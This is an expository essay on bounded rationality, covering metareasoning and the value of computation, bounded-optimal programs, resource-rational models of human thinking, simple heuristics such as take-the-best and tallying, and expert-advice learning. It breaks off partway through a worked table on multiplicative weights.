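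That limit applies to the average, and an optimal agent may think for much longer in a particular case. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain action as often as it likes, and each simulation slightly reduces its utility. If the reduction is small enough, the agent should continue whenever the numbers of successes and failures differ by no more than one. They may stay that close for any length of time, so there is no maximum number of simulations. Hay and colleagues show that a maximum does exist in some other problems. If the uncertain action's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation reduces utility by a thousandth of the value of a success, an optimal agent never runs more than 247 simulations.

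### The regress

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, explains this using notation from the economist John Conlisk. Let P be the original problem and F(P) the problem of solving P while accounting for the cost of deliberation. Solving F(P) requires deliberation too, so the agent should consider F(F(P)), then F(F(F(P))), and so on forever. Many people have concluded that an agent with limited resources must give up on optimising altogether.

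Even F(P) is usually too hard to solve exactly. The full value of a computation includes everything it might lead to, since its result may make another computation worthwhile. An ideal metareasoner would therefore have to solve an equation of this form, where s is what the agent has found out so far:

V(s) = the larger of (a) the expected utility of the best action in s, and (b) the highest value, over all available computations c, of E[V(s after c)] − cost(c)

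Tuisov notes that solving such equations is generally as difficult as the search problem that the agent started with.

Russell and Wefald avoided this by evaluating each computation as if it were the last one before acting. This one-step estimate is exact in the choice between A and B, where a single computation reveals everything. It is wrong when several results together would change the agent's choice but no single one would. Suppose instead that B is worth 14 if it passes two independent checks and 4 otherwise. B has an even chance of passing each check, and each check run subtracts 0.1 from the agent's final value. After passing one check, B has an expected value of 9, which is still below A's 10. The one-step estimate therefore values the first check at −0.1, and an agent using it would act at once. But B will pass both checks a quarter of the time, for a gain of 4. The agent will run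 the second check only if B passes the first, so the expected deduction for checks is 0.15. The full value of starting is 0.25 × 4 − 0.15 = 0.85.

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) showed that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general" but works well in practice. Their program for the board game Othello used the assumption to decide which positions to examine. It soundly beat a standard search method that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them. Hay and colleagues later proved that the one-step rule never continues when an optimal agent would stop, although it often stops too soon.

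The Othello result suggests that the regress needn't matter much in practice. If an estimate takes far less computation than it saves, an agent can benefit from one level of metareasoning without asking whether that level was the best use of its time. But this doesn't guarantee that the agent is close to optimal.

### Learning when to stop

An agent can also do most of its metareasoning in advance, by using earlier problems to learn a quick rule for how long to think. Researchers now do this with reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Each token, a word or part of a word, takes time and money to produce.

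*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a training method, introduced by De Sabbata and colleagues in 2024, that uses the value of computation as a reward. For a question x, a correct answer y and a chain of reasoning z, the reward is

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

where γ is the price of a token. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the chain has 500 tokens, so that it costs 0.5. If it raises the model's probability of giving the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain in the (natural) logarithm is 1.1 and the reward is 0.6. If the probability was already 0.9 and rises to 0.99, the gain is about 0.1 and the reward is −0.4. Models trained this way learned to write shorter chains for easier problems and longer ones for harder problems.

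In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose at the start of each response whether to answer almost immediately, reason briefly or reason at length. On 500 mathematics problems not seen in training, average response length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model was more accurate when it chose to be brief, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the easier problems. The training saved about 142,000 tokens for each right answer lost, so according to the theory it was an improvement if a right answer is worth less than that many tokens.

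Reasoning models don't reliably acquire this skill without such training. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that they fail to ration computation across questions. Sharing a token budget between questions is a demanding test of metareasoning, because the model must compare what a token could achieve on each. *MetaCtrl* (2026) attributes overthinking in these models to faulty metareasoning and proposes a controller that reassesses the value of continuing as the model reasons. *When2Think* (2026) warns that methods for saving computation can give harder problems too little.

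*MetaCtrl* also notes that longer reasoning doesn't always improve performance, which conflicts with a basic result of the theory. Tuisov proves that, cost aside, a computation can't lower the expected quality of a choice, because an agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of what it learns. A language model that abandons a correct answer after further reasoning violates this assumption, so its metareasoning has to allow for the chance that more thinking will do harm.

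*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tests an agent that metareasons while it works, treating the choice of what to compute next as an explicit part of its task. With three leading models and four benchmarks, this agent outperformed a counterpart using direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it often kept improving at budgets where the counterpart had stopped. It also used more of its budget, so part of the gain may come from thinking for longer instead of choosing better what to think about, but the benefit of a single level of metareasoning still outweighed its overhead.

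### Choosing the program instead of the computation

Training a model to ration its thinking moves part of the optimisation from the agent to its builders. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposed moving all of it. They object that type II rationality is too demanding for any agent. For each move, a type II rational chess program would run whichever sequence of computations finds the best move within the time limit, but working out which sequence that is may take an enormous calculation. The definition doesn't justify using a worse sequence that takes less computation to find.

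Russell and Subramanian therefore define optimality for whole programs. A bounded-optimal program for a machine M is

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of Σ p(e) × V(l, M, e)

Here L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, p(e) is the probability that the agent will be in environment e, and V(l, M, e) is the utility of everything that happens if M runs program l there. The sum is over all the environments under consideration. The formula doesn't need a separate penalty for time spent thinking, because V already includes the effects of what happens while the machine computes. For example, a chess program that searched every game to the end would choose perfect moves, but its V would be low because it would run out of time and lose.

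Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Only a small fraction of these play legal chess, but at least one of them, though nobody knows which, would score best on average against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules.

Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a much simpler task. A machine reads the handwritten postcode on each letter and has to choose a bin for it before the next letter arrives. The designer has several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order, and when time runs out the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished. If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will arrive, the best program is the single most accurate network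 that finishes in time. When arrival times are uncertain, running several networks in sequence may do better.

Suppose a fast network takes 1 second and is right half the time, a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slow network alone finishes in time for half the letters, so it sorts 45% of all letters correctly. The fast one alone finishes in time for 90% and also sorts 45% correctly. If the machine runs the fast network and then the slow one, half the letters get the fast network's answer and 40% get the slow network's, so it sorts 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 61% correctly.

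In a simulation with 40 networks, Russell and Subramanian found that the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% when letters arrived about six times a minute. The gain required no extra hardware and grew as arrival times became more variable. The designer doesn't need to know the networks' accuracies in advance. If each network is within ε of the best that training could produce, and each estimate of accuracy is within δ of the truth, the program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ.

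For more complicated tasks, Russell and Subramanian relax the requirement by allowing a faster machine. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

V* is a program's worst result across environments of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. The program is basically sound if it needs only a faster machine to do as well as any other program in sufficiently complex environments. Computer scientists ignore constant factors for similar reasons when they compare algorithms' running times.

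This looser standard lets a designer build one program for any deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. To match a specialist program built for a single deadline, it needs a machine four times as fast. If the specialist program takes t seconds, the first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t. Running every procedure up to and including that one takes less than 4t seconds on the original machine, and so less than t on the faster one. The general program still needs a signal that time is up, or a target quality at which to stop.

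The best program for a machine need not contain any probabilities. In the mail sorter, the designer uses the distribution of arrival times to put the networks in order. The finished machine runs them in that order and uses the latest answer. It stores no probability that a letter will arrive in the next 4 seconds, has no representation of utility and does no metareasoning. The designer chooses the program that maximises expected utility, but the program itself is a heuristic. On another machine, or in another environment, the best program might compute with explicit probabilities throughout.

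### The designer's problem

Das considers bounded optimality the right goal but objects that it only shifts the burden of rationality to the designer. For any reasonably complex task, the designer will find it extremely hard to build the best program or to prove that a program is the best. Some of this difficulty appears even in the mail sorter. Russell and Subramanian's methods are fast for several common distributions of arrival times. But they cite a result by John Binder that if the designer can only look up the distribution one value at a time, finding the best sequence may take a number of look-ups exponential in the size of the problem.

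Das uses an agent called Mary to illustrate the general difficulty. Mary sees 100 examples and must predict which of two classes each belongs to. She learns the answer after each prediction and wants to get as many right as possible. Full Bayesian updating would take too much computation. Several standard machine-learning methods are fast enough, but none of them is best in every domain, so even specifying Mary's computing limits precisely doesn't determine which one she should use.

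Bounded optimality also depends on the probabilities that the designer assigns to different environments. The two-network sequence described above is best if letters arrive at any time in a 10-second period. If they turn out to arrive after exactly 5.5 seconds, the slow network never finishes in time when it runs second, and the sequence sorts only 50% of letters correctly, while the slow network alone would sort 90%. For an agent that has to hold conversations, buy plane tickets and do many other tasks, the best program for the whole mixture may not be the best for any one task. Das recommends testing agents on problems that are as realistic as possible and using the best program anyone has found so far.

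That recommendation needs a way to compare programs, but nobody has to find the optimum. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, offers a standard of this kind. He gives a program π the score

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where U(π) is how well it performs the task and C(π) is the cost of the resources it uses, and he calls it resource rational to the extent that the score is high. A theorist makes this assessment from outside. The agent doesn't have to consider the formula or try to maximise it, so the regress never gets started. The program with the highest score may be one that never deliberates. Simon's satisficing can also fit the formula, if the theorist counts every program that reaches the target as equally good.

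Icard defines the cost of using a resource as the value of what the agent could otherwise have done with it. If the same neurons help to recognise both words and colours, the cost of using them to read a word is the value of using them to identify a colour instead. Researchers can rarely list every alternative use, so they measure time, memory or energy and assume that the true cost is proportional to that measure. They often estimate the conversion rate from data, but they have to use the same rate for every program they compare, which makes it harder to explain away any behaviour by inventing a suitable cost.

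Das's objection about intractability does not defeat this version of the standard, since we can often tell which of two programs does better without knowing the best one. The standard still depends on the choice of environments as much as bounded optimality does. Icard accepts that its assessments also depend on how the theorist describes the task and the costs.

### Resource-rational analysis of human thinking

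Psychologists use the same idea to work out how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe a method with five steps:

1. State the problem that some mental ability solves.
2. Propose which basic operations the mind has available for it, and what each one costs.
3. Derive the algorithm, built from those operations, with the best trade-off between results and costs.
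4. Compare its predictions with people's behaviour.
5. Revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind where the predictions fail, and repeat.

The third step chooses, from all the heuristics a brain could run, the one that maximises the expected utility of its result minus its expected cost. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, development and learning have usually solved this problem already, and that people rely on the resulting heuristics rather than solving it for each decision.

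The method can make sense of behaviour that looks irrational by ordinary decision theory. When people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random, they tend to pick each one about as often as it pays, though they would earn more by always picking the better one. Vul and colleagues (2014) calculated how many times an agent should simulate the outcome before each choice to earn the most per unit of time. If acting takes at most three times as long as simulating, one simulation is optimal, and choosing this way produces the matching behaviour. The optimal number of simulations rises with the stakes, and in experiments people do shift towards the better option when they can win more money.

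Lieder and colleagues (2017) used a computer to search for new heuristics. In the task they studied, a participant chooses between several bets on an event such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The screen shows the probability of each colour but hides each payoff until the participant clicks on it, so the clicks record what information people look for and when they stop. The computer derived strategies that balance winnings against the cost of gathering information. When the stakes were small and one colour was very likely, it found a heuristic that psychologists hadn't described before: check what each bet pays for the most likely colour, and take the first bet that pays enough. This combines satisficing with take-the-best, a rule that decides on the most important cue alone. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use the heuristic for the kind of problem where it is optimal.

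This is better evidence for the method than an explanation of a known bias, because the prediction came before anyone had looked for the behaviour. Other comparisons are more mixed. In research on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, but their planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. If different ways of thinking can score almost as well as the best one, we can't tell much from a high score about which one a person is using. In experiments where people judge at their own pace whether more dots are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than they should before answering, which contradicts the common view that people think too little.

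Critics doubt that the mind solves an optimisation problem. Simon argued in 1991 that its solutions to hard problems tend to be somewhat arbitrary and that studying bounded rationality "is not the study of optimization in relation to task environments". Van Rooij and colleagues (2019) object that finding the best strategy for a limited agent is often as hard as the task itself. Rich and colleagues (2020) extend this to evolution, which can't be relied on to find the optimum of an intractable problem any more than a person can. This challenges the assumption that evolution and learning have already found the best strategy. Icard, who is sympathetic to the method, agrees that the concern is relevant and adds that theorists often can't compute the best program for a complex setting.

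Lieder and Griffiths concede part of the point. They don't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, because evolution and learning have limits too, and they say it is too early to know how close people come. They also propose the weaker standard of using the best heuristic given what the agent has been able to learn about its environment. That answers the complaint that people can't know the true probabilities, but finding that heuristic may be just as intractable.

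A separate concern is that the fifth step lets a researcher whose predictions fail change the assumed operations or the resources they require until the model fits. The researcher may also stop while substantial discrepancies remain, provided the constraints are as accurate as the evidence allows. A failed prediction therefore counts against a particular model of the mind but never against the claim that people use their resources well. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a tool for building models, so only the models have to be falsifiable, and the betting experiment shows that they can be. The evidence for the heuristic it uncovered comes from what people clicked on, and would stand even if the heuristic turned out not to be optimal.

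## Heuristics that use no probabilities

The betting heuristic that Lieder and colleagues discovered by computer combines satisficing with take-the-best. Both are older than resource-rational analysis. Their best-known defenders argue that an agent can do well with procedures that contain no probabilities, and sometimes better than with methods that use more information. They don't present the two heuristics as solutions to an optimisation problem.

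In January 2009 an airliner hit a flock of geese near LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost thrust in both engines. Whether it could glide back depended on its weight, speed and altitude and on the wind. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann recount how the copilot, Jeffrey Skiles, later explained the crew's decision. Pilots watch whether their destination stays still in the windshield. If it rises, the plane will fall short, and if it sinks, the plane will overshoot. The crew concluded that LaGuardia was out of reach and landed on the Hudson River. In later simulations, the plane consistently crashed before reaching the airport. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) write in *Homo Heuristicus* that bats, birds and dragonflies catch their prey by a similar method, holding it at a constant visual angle.

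### Satisficing

An apartment hunter can satisfice as Simon's house seller did. She sets an aspiration level, such as a rent below $1,500 and a commute under half an hour, and takes the first apartment that meets it. To maximise expected utility, she would need probabilities, such as the probability that apartment B will still be available if the landlord of apartment A turns her down. A satisficer ignores such probabilities and doesn't have to remember the apartments she rejected.

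The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to satisficing. The next apartment might have been much better, and finding a sensible aspiration level may take as much calculation as optimising would. The second objection is weaker when a rough level is good enough. Suppose apartments are equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100, and each inspection subtracts 2 points. The best aspiration level is 80, which yields 80 points on average after these deductions. A level of 70 yields 78 and a level of 90 yields 75, so a satisficer who guesses anywhere in that range loses at most 5 points on average. But a level of 95 yields only 57.5, because she has to inspect 20 apartments on average.

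### Default rules and standing plans

The philosopher John Pollock studied rules that support a conclusion until the agent learns something that counts against it. If an object looks red, the agent concludes that it is red and can act on this at once. A trustworthy witness who says the object is white gives the agent a reason to believe that it is not red, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If the agent instead learns that a red lamp is shining on the object, it has an undercutting defeater. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer evidence of that. If the agent then learns that the lamp was off, it can return to its conclusion.

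The agent never computes the probability that the object is red, and it doesn't have to list every circumstance in which appearances mislead. But a default rule can go badly wrong when base rates matter. Inferring a cracked seal from the compressor's alarm by default would be wrong 85% of the time. Two equally strong defaults may also conflict and leave the agent with no conclusion. Errors also accumulate, and the rules include no way to track them. If an agent accepts 100 independent conclusions that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%.

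Computer scientists call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, use it in a simulated household assistant that must work out which object a person means by requests such as "place a fruit on the table". The assistant consistently outperformed baselines that rely on language models, but default reasoning accounts for only part of this result, because the assistant also uses simple heuristics about the user's habits and a language model of its own.

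Pollock also objected to the idea that agents should look for the best plan. Someone who makes 300 decisions in a week, with two options each time, has 2^300 possible plans (about 10^90), which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. He recommended adopting a good enough plan and looking for small improvements to it. This can leave the agent with a plan that no small change would improve, even though a completely different plan would be much better.

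The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that having a plan leaves an agent with less to think about. A person who intends to reach the bank before it closes at four still has to decide how to get there, but can dismiss an invitation to a film at three without weighing it against the errand. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. The agent checks new options against its plans, discards those that conflict, and deliberates only about the rest. An override lets the agent consider a conflicting option if it looks important enough, as when the person on the way to the bank sees someone collapse.

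The filter saves the agent from computing the expected utility of its current plan and of every option it discards. It fails when a discarded option would have been better, or when the agent persists with a plan that has become pointless. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often agents should reconsider their plans, using a simulated grid on which opportunities to score appear and vanish. When the grid changed slowly, agents that stuck to their plans did better than those that often reconsidered, but they did worse when it changed quickly.

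### Take-the-best and tallying

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things is larger, or scores higher on some other measure. It uses cues, which are features that tend to go with a high score. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, illustrate it with the populations of German cities:

1. If you recognise only one of the two cities, choose that one. If you recognise neither, guess.
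2. If you recognise both, check the most reliable cue.
3. If you know that one city has the feature, and the other lacks it or you don't know whether it has it, choose the first city and stop.
4. Otherwise, go to the next most reliable cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

A cue's validity measures how reliable it is. For example, among pairs of cities in which only one has a football team in the top division, the city with the team is larger 87% of the time, so this cue has a validity of 0.87. Someone who recognises both Hamburg and Cologne, and knows all the facts, would compare them as follows.

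| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | continue |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes | continue |
| Top-division football team | 0.87 | yes | yes | continue |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes | continue |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no | choose Hamburg |

The answer is correct, since Hamburg had about 1.65 million inhabitants and Cologne about 950,000. The person never considers the remaining four cues. One of them favours Cologne, because its licence plates begin with a single letter, which is more common for large cities.

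Tallying counts the features each city has and chooses the city with more. Hamburg and Cologne have five each, so a person who tallies has to guess. Tallying requires knowing only which way each cue points, while take-the-best also requires knowing the order in which to consider them. Neither method requires working out the cues' weights or correlations, and neither produces a probability that the answer is right.

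In take-the-best, the first cue that separates the two cities decides the answer, regardless of any other evidence. Essen and Nuremberg match on the first two cues, but only Nuremberg had a top-division team. The rule therefore picks Nuremberg as the larger city, although Essen had over 130,000 more people.

### The 1996 simulation and later tests

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which form 3,403 pairs. They used nine cues and simulated people with different levels of knowledge, varying both the number of cities they recognised and the share of facts they knew about those cities from none to all. In each case, a recognised city was larger than an unrecognised one about 80% of the time, a figure based on a survey of 26 students in Chicago.

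Colleagues in statistics and economics suggested rival methods, five of which were tested. Two were tallying and a version of it that weights each feature by its validity. Two linear models, one weighted and one unweighted, also subtracted points for features a city lacked. Multiple regression, the most sophisticated method, used the cities' actual populations to choose weights that allow for correlations between features.

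Across all levels of knowledge, take-the-best and weighted tallying were right 65.8% of the time on average, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. The two linear models were right about 62% of the time. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, while the other five methods used all 20. A version of take-the-best that checked the cues in random order was right 64.7% of the time.

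The linear models did worse mainly because they often ranked cities the person had never heard of above cities the person recognised. Most cities lack most of the features, and a recognised city lost points for each one it lacked. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made the models follow the recognition rule, the gap disappeared, so how the models combined the cues had little to do with it.

Recognition also explains why knowing more sometimes made the simulated people less accurate. Someone who recognises half the cities but knows nothing else about them can use recognition in about half the pairs, and is right in 80% of those. They guess the other pairs and get half of them right, so their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. If that person learns to recognise every city but learns nothing else, they have to guess every time and their accuracy falls to 50%.

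This simulation shows that one cue at a time can be enough to summarise a set of known cities. It doesn't show how well the methods predict, because the regression weights and the order of the cues came from the same cities used to test the methods. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that take-the-best does well on unseen cities when few cities are available to learn from, and that its success against regression extends to 19 other tasks. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues defend the rational norms that Gigerenzer and Goldstein reject, but in *Fast, frugal, and rational* they report a similar pattern from comparing take-the-best with methods that included a neural network.

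Şimşek and Buckmann used 63 data sets on subjects ranging from biology to sport. When the methods learned from half the objects in each set and compared pairs from the other half, logistic regression was right 74.7% of the time, take-the-best 74.3%, the single best cue 73.4% and tallying 72.5%. But with only a few training examples, tallying was generally the most accurate. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) also tested stronger methods, including random forests and support vector machines, on 56 data sets. On average the heuristics were a few percentage points less accurate than the best method, though on many data sets they were the most accurate for at least some training sample sizes. These results justify using heuristics when data or computing power is limited, but they don't support the general claim that less information is better.

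### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

The usual explanation is a formula for a method's expected squared error, which Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, apply to decision-making:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

The irreducible error is noise that no method can predict. Bias is how far off a method's predictions are on average over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another.

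Suppose red cars of a certain model last 204,000 km on average and blue ones 196,000 km, with a standard deviation of 40,000 km within each colour. A buyer doesn't know these figures but has records for ten cars of each colour, and wants to predict how long a red car will last. In thousands of kilometres, the average of the ten red cars has no bias and a variance of 40²/10 = 160. The average of all 20 cars has a bias of 4, because it ignores colour, but its variance is only 40²/20 = 80. Its error is therefore 4² + 80 = 96. (Noise adds 1,600 to both figures.)

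Colour makes a real difference here, but the buyer still predicts better by ignoring it. The two methods are equally good with 50 cars of each colour. With 100 of each, the error is 16 for the red average and 24 for the overall average, so the buyer should take colour into account.

Small samples cause similar trouble in a different task, choosing the larger of two cities, where each answer is scored as right or wrong. Regression has to estimate a weight for every cue, and with little data it may even get a cue's direction wrong. Tallying estimates only the directions, so it has fewer ways to go wrong.

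Take-the-best does well when the cues differ greatly in importance. If four cues should be weighted 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first can't be outweighed, since the others add up to only 7. If the first cue is tied, the second likewise outweighs the remaining two, and so on, so take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum. It also does well when the cues are strongly correlated, because the others add little after the best cue. In the city data, though, the average correlation was only 0.19 in absolute value, so this can't fully explain the result there.

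When several cues are independent and about equally good, take-the-best ignores most of the evidence. If each of five independent cues always favours one of the two options and is right 70% of the time, tallying follows the majority and is right 84% of the time, while take-the-best follows one cue and is right only 70% of the time. Tallying is ideal here but does badly when there is one good cue and several poor ones.

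### The Bayesian reply

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, give a different explanation of these results. Regression gives each cue a weight, and a Bayesian can add a prior that the weights are probably close to zero. In their first model, the agent also knows which way each cue points. As the prior gets stronger, the weights all shrink towards zero, but their ratios in size approach one. Only these ratios affect the choice, so in the limit the agent counts cues, which is tallying.

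The second model has a prior that suppresses information about correlations between cues. When the suppression is total, the weight of each cue depends only on its own validity. If the agent then follows the cue with the strongest signal, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

Parpart and colleagues tested priors of different strengths on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to show that heuristics work well. A prior of intermediate strength did best on all 20. On data about house prices, take-the-best did better than ordinary regression with 20 training cases but worse with 100. They conclude that discarding information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that heuristics do well because they resemble strong priors that roughly fit the environment.

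The car buyer would predict better with an intermediate prior. Ignoring colour amounts to being certain that it makes no difference, while using only the red cars amounts to having no expectation about the difference. A Bayesian who expects each colour to differ from the overall average by about 4 would start from the average of all 20 cars and move one-sixth of the way towards the red average. This prediction has an error of about 93, compared with 96 for ignoring colour and 160 for using only the red cars. With 100 cars of each colour, the Bayesian would move two-thirds of the way, and the error would be about 13, compared with 24 and 16.

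This is a good reply to the claim that ignoring information is best in itself, but it doesn't show that a person who counts cues has a prior. The equivalence concerns which option the agent chooses. A person who merely counts stores no distribution over weights and updates nothing, so for them it is an as-if description. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses heuristics because they approximate a better Bayesian model with less computation, or runs the better model and only appears to use heuristics.

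Take-the-best is harder to classify, because a validity of 0.87 is a frequency and looks like a probability. But the rule uses validities only to order the cues. Any other numbers that gave the same order would lead to the same choices, so the validities don't function as probabilities when the agent chooses. An agent that estimated them from experience might have used explicit probabilities earlier, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer did when building the mail sorter.

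The Bayesian derivation also doesn't explain why take-the-best relies on a single cue. The prior explains why the agent ignores correlations, but the second model turns into take-the-best only if the agent also follows the strongest cue. If the agent counts the cues instead, the same model with the same prior turns into tallying.

Fu and Sridharan object that this analysis covers only a few basic heuristics and assumes that the agent knows all the possible states and outcomes. They argue that when the agent doesn't know these, the optimal solution is ill-defined and probability estimates may become meaningless. Their objection limits what the equivalence proves, but it doesn't show that heuristics do better in such conditions. *Robust priors for regularized regression* combines the two approaches in a method that first fits tallying or take-the-best, then pulls the regression weights towards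 the heuristic's solution instead of towards zero.

### What chooses the heuristic?

If each heuristic suits only some problems, an agent needs a way to choose the right one. The obvious method is to estimate how well each heuristic would do, so critics may suspect that the choice reintroduces probabilities.

Agents can learn what they need from very little experience. Suppose a cue is right 80% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which way it points. Şimşek and Buckmann's formulas imply that after one informative example, the agent will judge a new pair correctly 68% of the time. After three examples the figure is about 74%, and it never exceeds 80%. The agent only has to count how often the cue pointed each way.

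Finding the best order for the cues is much harder. With nine cues there are about 186 million combinations of orders and directions, and the general problem is NP-complete. But an agent can do nearly as well by ranking the cues by validity, measured separately for each one, provided that it gets feedback on its answers. On the German cities, the best possible order was right 75.8% of the time, ranking by validity 74.2% and a random order 70%.

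Evolution may have selected some heuristics. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that rats prefer foods they recognise from having eaten them or smelled them on another rat's breath, and avoid unfamiliar ones. The objection that evolution can't find the optimum of an intractable problem is weaker here, because the claim is only that the rule works well enough. However, a rule that evolved in one environment may fail in another. Brand advertising, for example, exploits the same preference for the familiar in people.

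A third answer, which Gigerenzer and his colleagues call ecological rationality, is that the environment determines which heuristic is right. *Cognitive success* supports this with the result that no method of inductive inference is reliable everywhere, which is a reason to use methods adapted to particular conditions. But the fit between a rule and its environment explains only why the rule succeeds, and doesn't give the agent a way to choose a rule. An agent that can't recognise its kind of environment must rely on trial and error or on a weighted pool of experts that tracks which rules have done well.

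None of these answers requires the agent to compute probabilities over outcomes whenever it chooses a rule. The objection doesn't favour Bayesian methods either, because the prior also has to be chosen somehow. Parpart and colleagues found that a prior of intermediate strength worked best on each data set, but an agent facing a new problem would still have to find that strength.

### When long-run effects are unknowable

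An agent can't learn from trial and error when it never sees the most important results of its choices. Thorstad and Mogensen consider a person deciding whether to get up early or sleep in. The choice affects whom the person meets and what they achieve, and it may affect the whole future of humanity. Some philosophers argue that such long-run effects account for most of the expected value of most options. If so, the person has no idea which option is better, and modelling all the consequences would take years longer than they have to decide.

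A Bayesian could still assign probabilities, but the decision might then depend on whether getting up early has a 10^−16 chance of preventing a catastrophe and sleeping in a 10^−14 chance, and people can't reliably distinguish such numbers. Thorstad and Mogensen also reject the proposal that the person use a set of probability functions, because almost any option is permissible if only one function has to rank it best, and almost none is if every function has to.

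They solve this by asking how the person should decide, which they treat as a separate question from which option is best. In their example, Frank buys the shares that maximise his expected utility, but only because voices in his head told him to, so he chose the right option by an irrational procedure. A person can also follow a rational procedure without knowing which option is best.

The right procedure depends on the stakes. Someone deciding when to get up should choose quickly by considering the short-run consequences. A donor with $500 should let a better-equipped organisation decide or, if that isn't possible, compare a few options using simple models. A donor with a billion dollars should gather substantial evidence and model the long-run effects in detail. Thorstad and Mogensen find these verdicts intuitively clear and give two reasons for them. First, detailed modelling takes more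 effort than a small decision justifies. Second, models of the far future need many inputs and untested assumptions, which increase their variance, so they may not lead to better choices even if effort is unlimited.

The argument from effort is the stronger of the two. Variance is a reason to distrust a complicated forecast, but ignoring the long run may introduce a large bias, since it leaves out the effects that are supposed to matter most. The car buyer can collect more records to find out whether to ignore colour, but nobody has observed how getting up early affects the distant future, so nobody can measure whether the simpler method predicts those effects any better. The case for the heuristic is that the person has to decide somehow, and no alternative is known to do better.

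## Pools of simple predictors: regret bounds, logical induction and bounded inductive agents

An agent that gets regular feedback can run many heuristics at once and give more influence to those that have done well, so it doesn't need to know in advance which one suits its environment. The heuristics can be as crude as tallying, because the agent's judgement comes from weighting them by their track records. Computer scientists first developed this idea for forecasting, and later researchers extended it to unproved mathematical statements and to actions.

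### Prediction from expert advice

In the basic problem, a learner faces a series of rounds. In each round, n experts give advice and the learner decides which of them to follow. Every expert then receives a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner receives the loss of the expert it followed. An expert can be a person, a heuristic or any other program. The learner's regret is

(the learner's total loss) − (the total loss of the expert that turned out best)

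Average regret is regret divided by the number of rounds. The learner assumes nothing about where the losses come from. The losses may be correlated in complicated ways, or an opponent may choose them to do as much damage as possible.

Against such an opponent, the learner has to randomise. Suppose one expert always predicts rain and another always predicts dry weather. If the learner picks an expert by a fixed rule, the opponent can make it wrong every day, as in Putnam's diagonal argument. One of the two experts is right at least half the time, so the average regret is at least 0.5. A learner that tosses a coin is wrong only half the time on average, because the opponent can't foresee the toss.

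The standard method, multiplicative weights, follows expert i with probability

p_i = exp(−η × L_i) / Σ_j exp(−η × L_j)

where L_i is the expert's total loss so far and η, the learning rate, controls how fast the learner reacts to losses. *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022) traces the method to the 1950s and notes that people in many fields discovered versions of it independently. Its uses include finding approximate solutions to two-player games and combining weak classifiers into a strong one.

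Suppose the experts are three weather forecasters, with a loss of 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. If η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, each mistake halves a forecaster's weight.

| | A | B | C | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of following, day 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Loss, day 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Probability of following, day 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Loss, day 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
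| Probability of following, day 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

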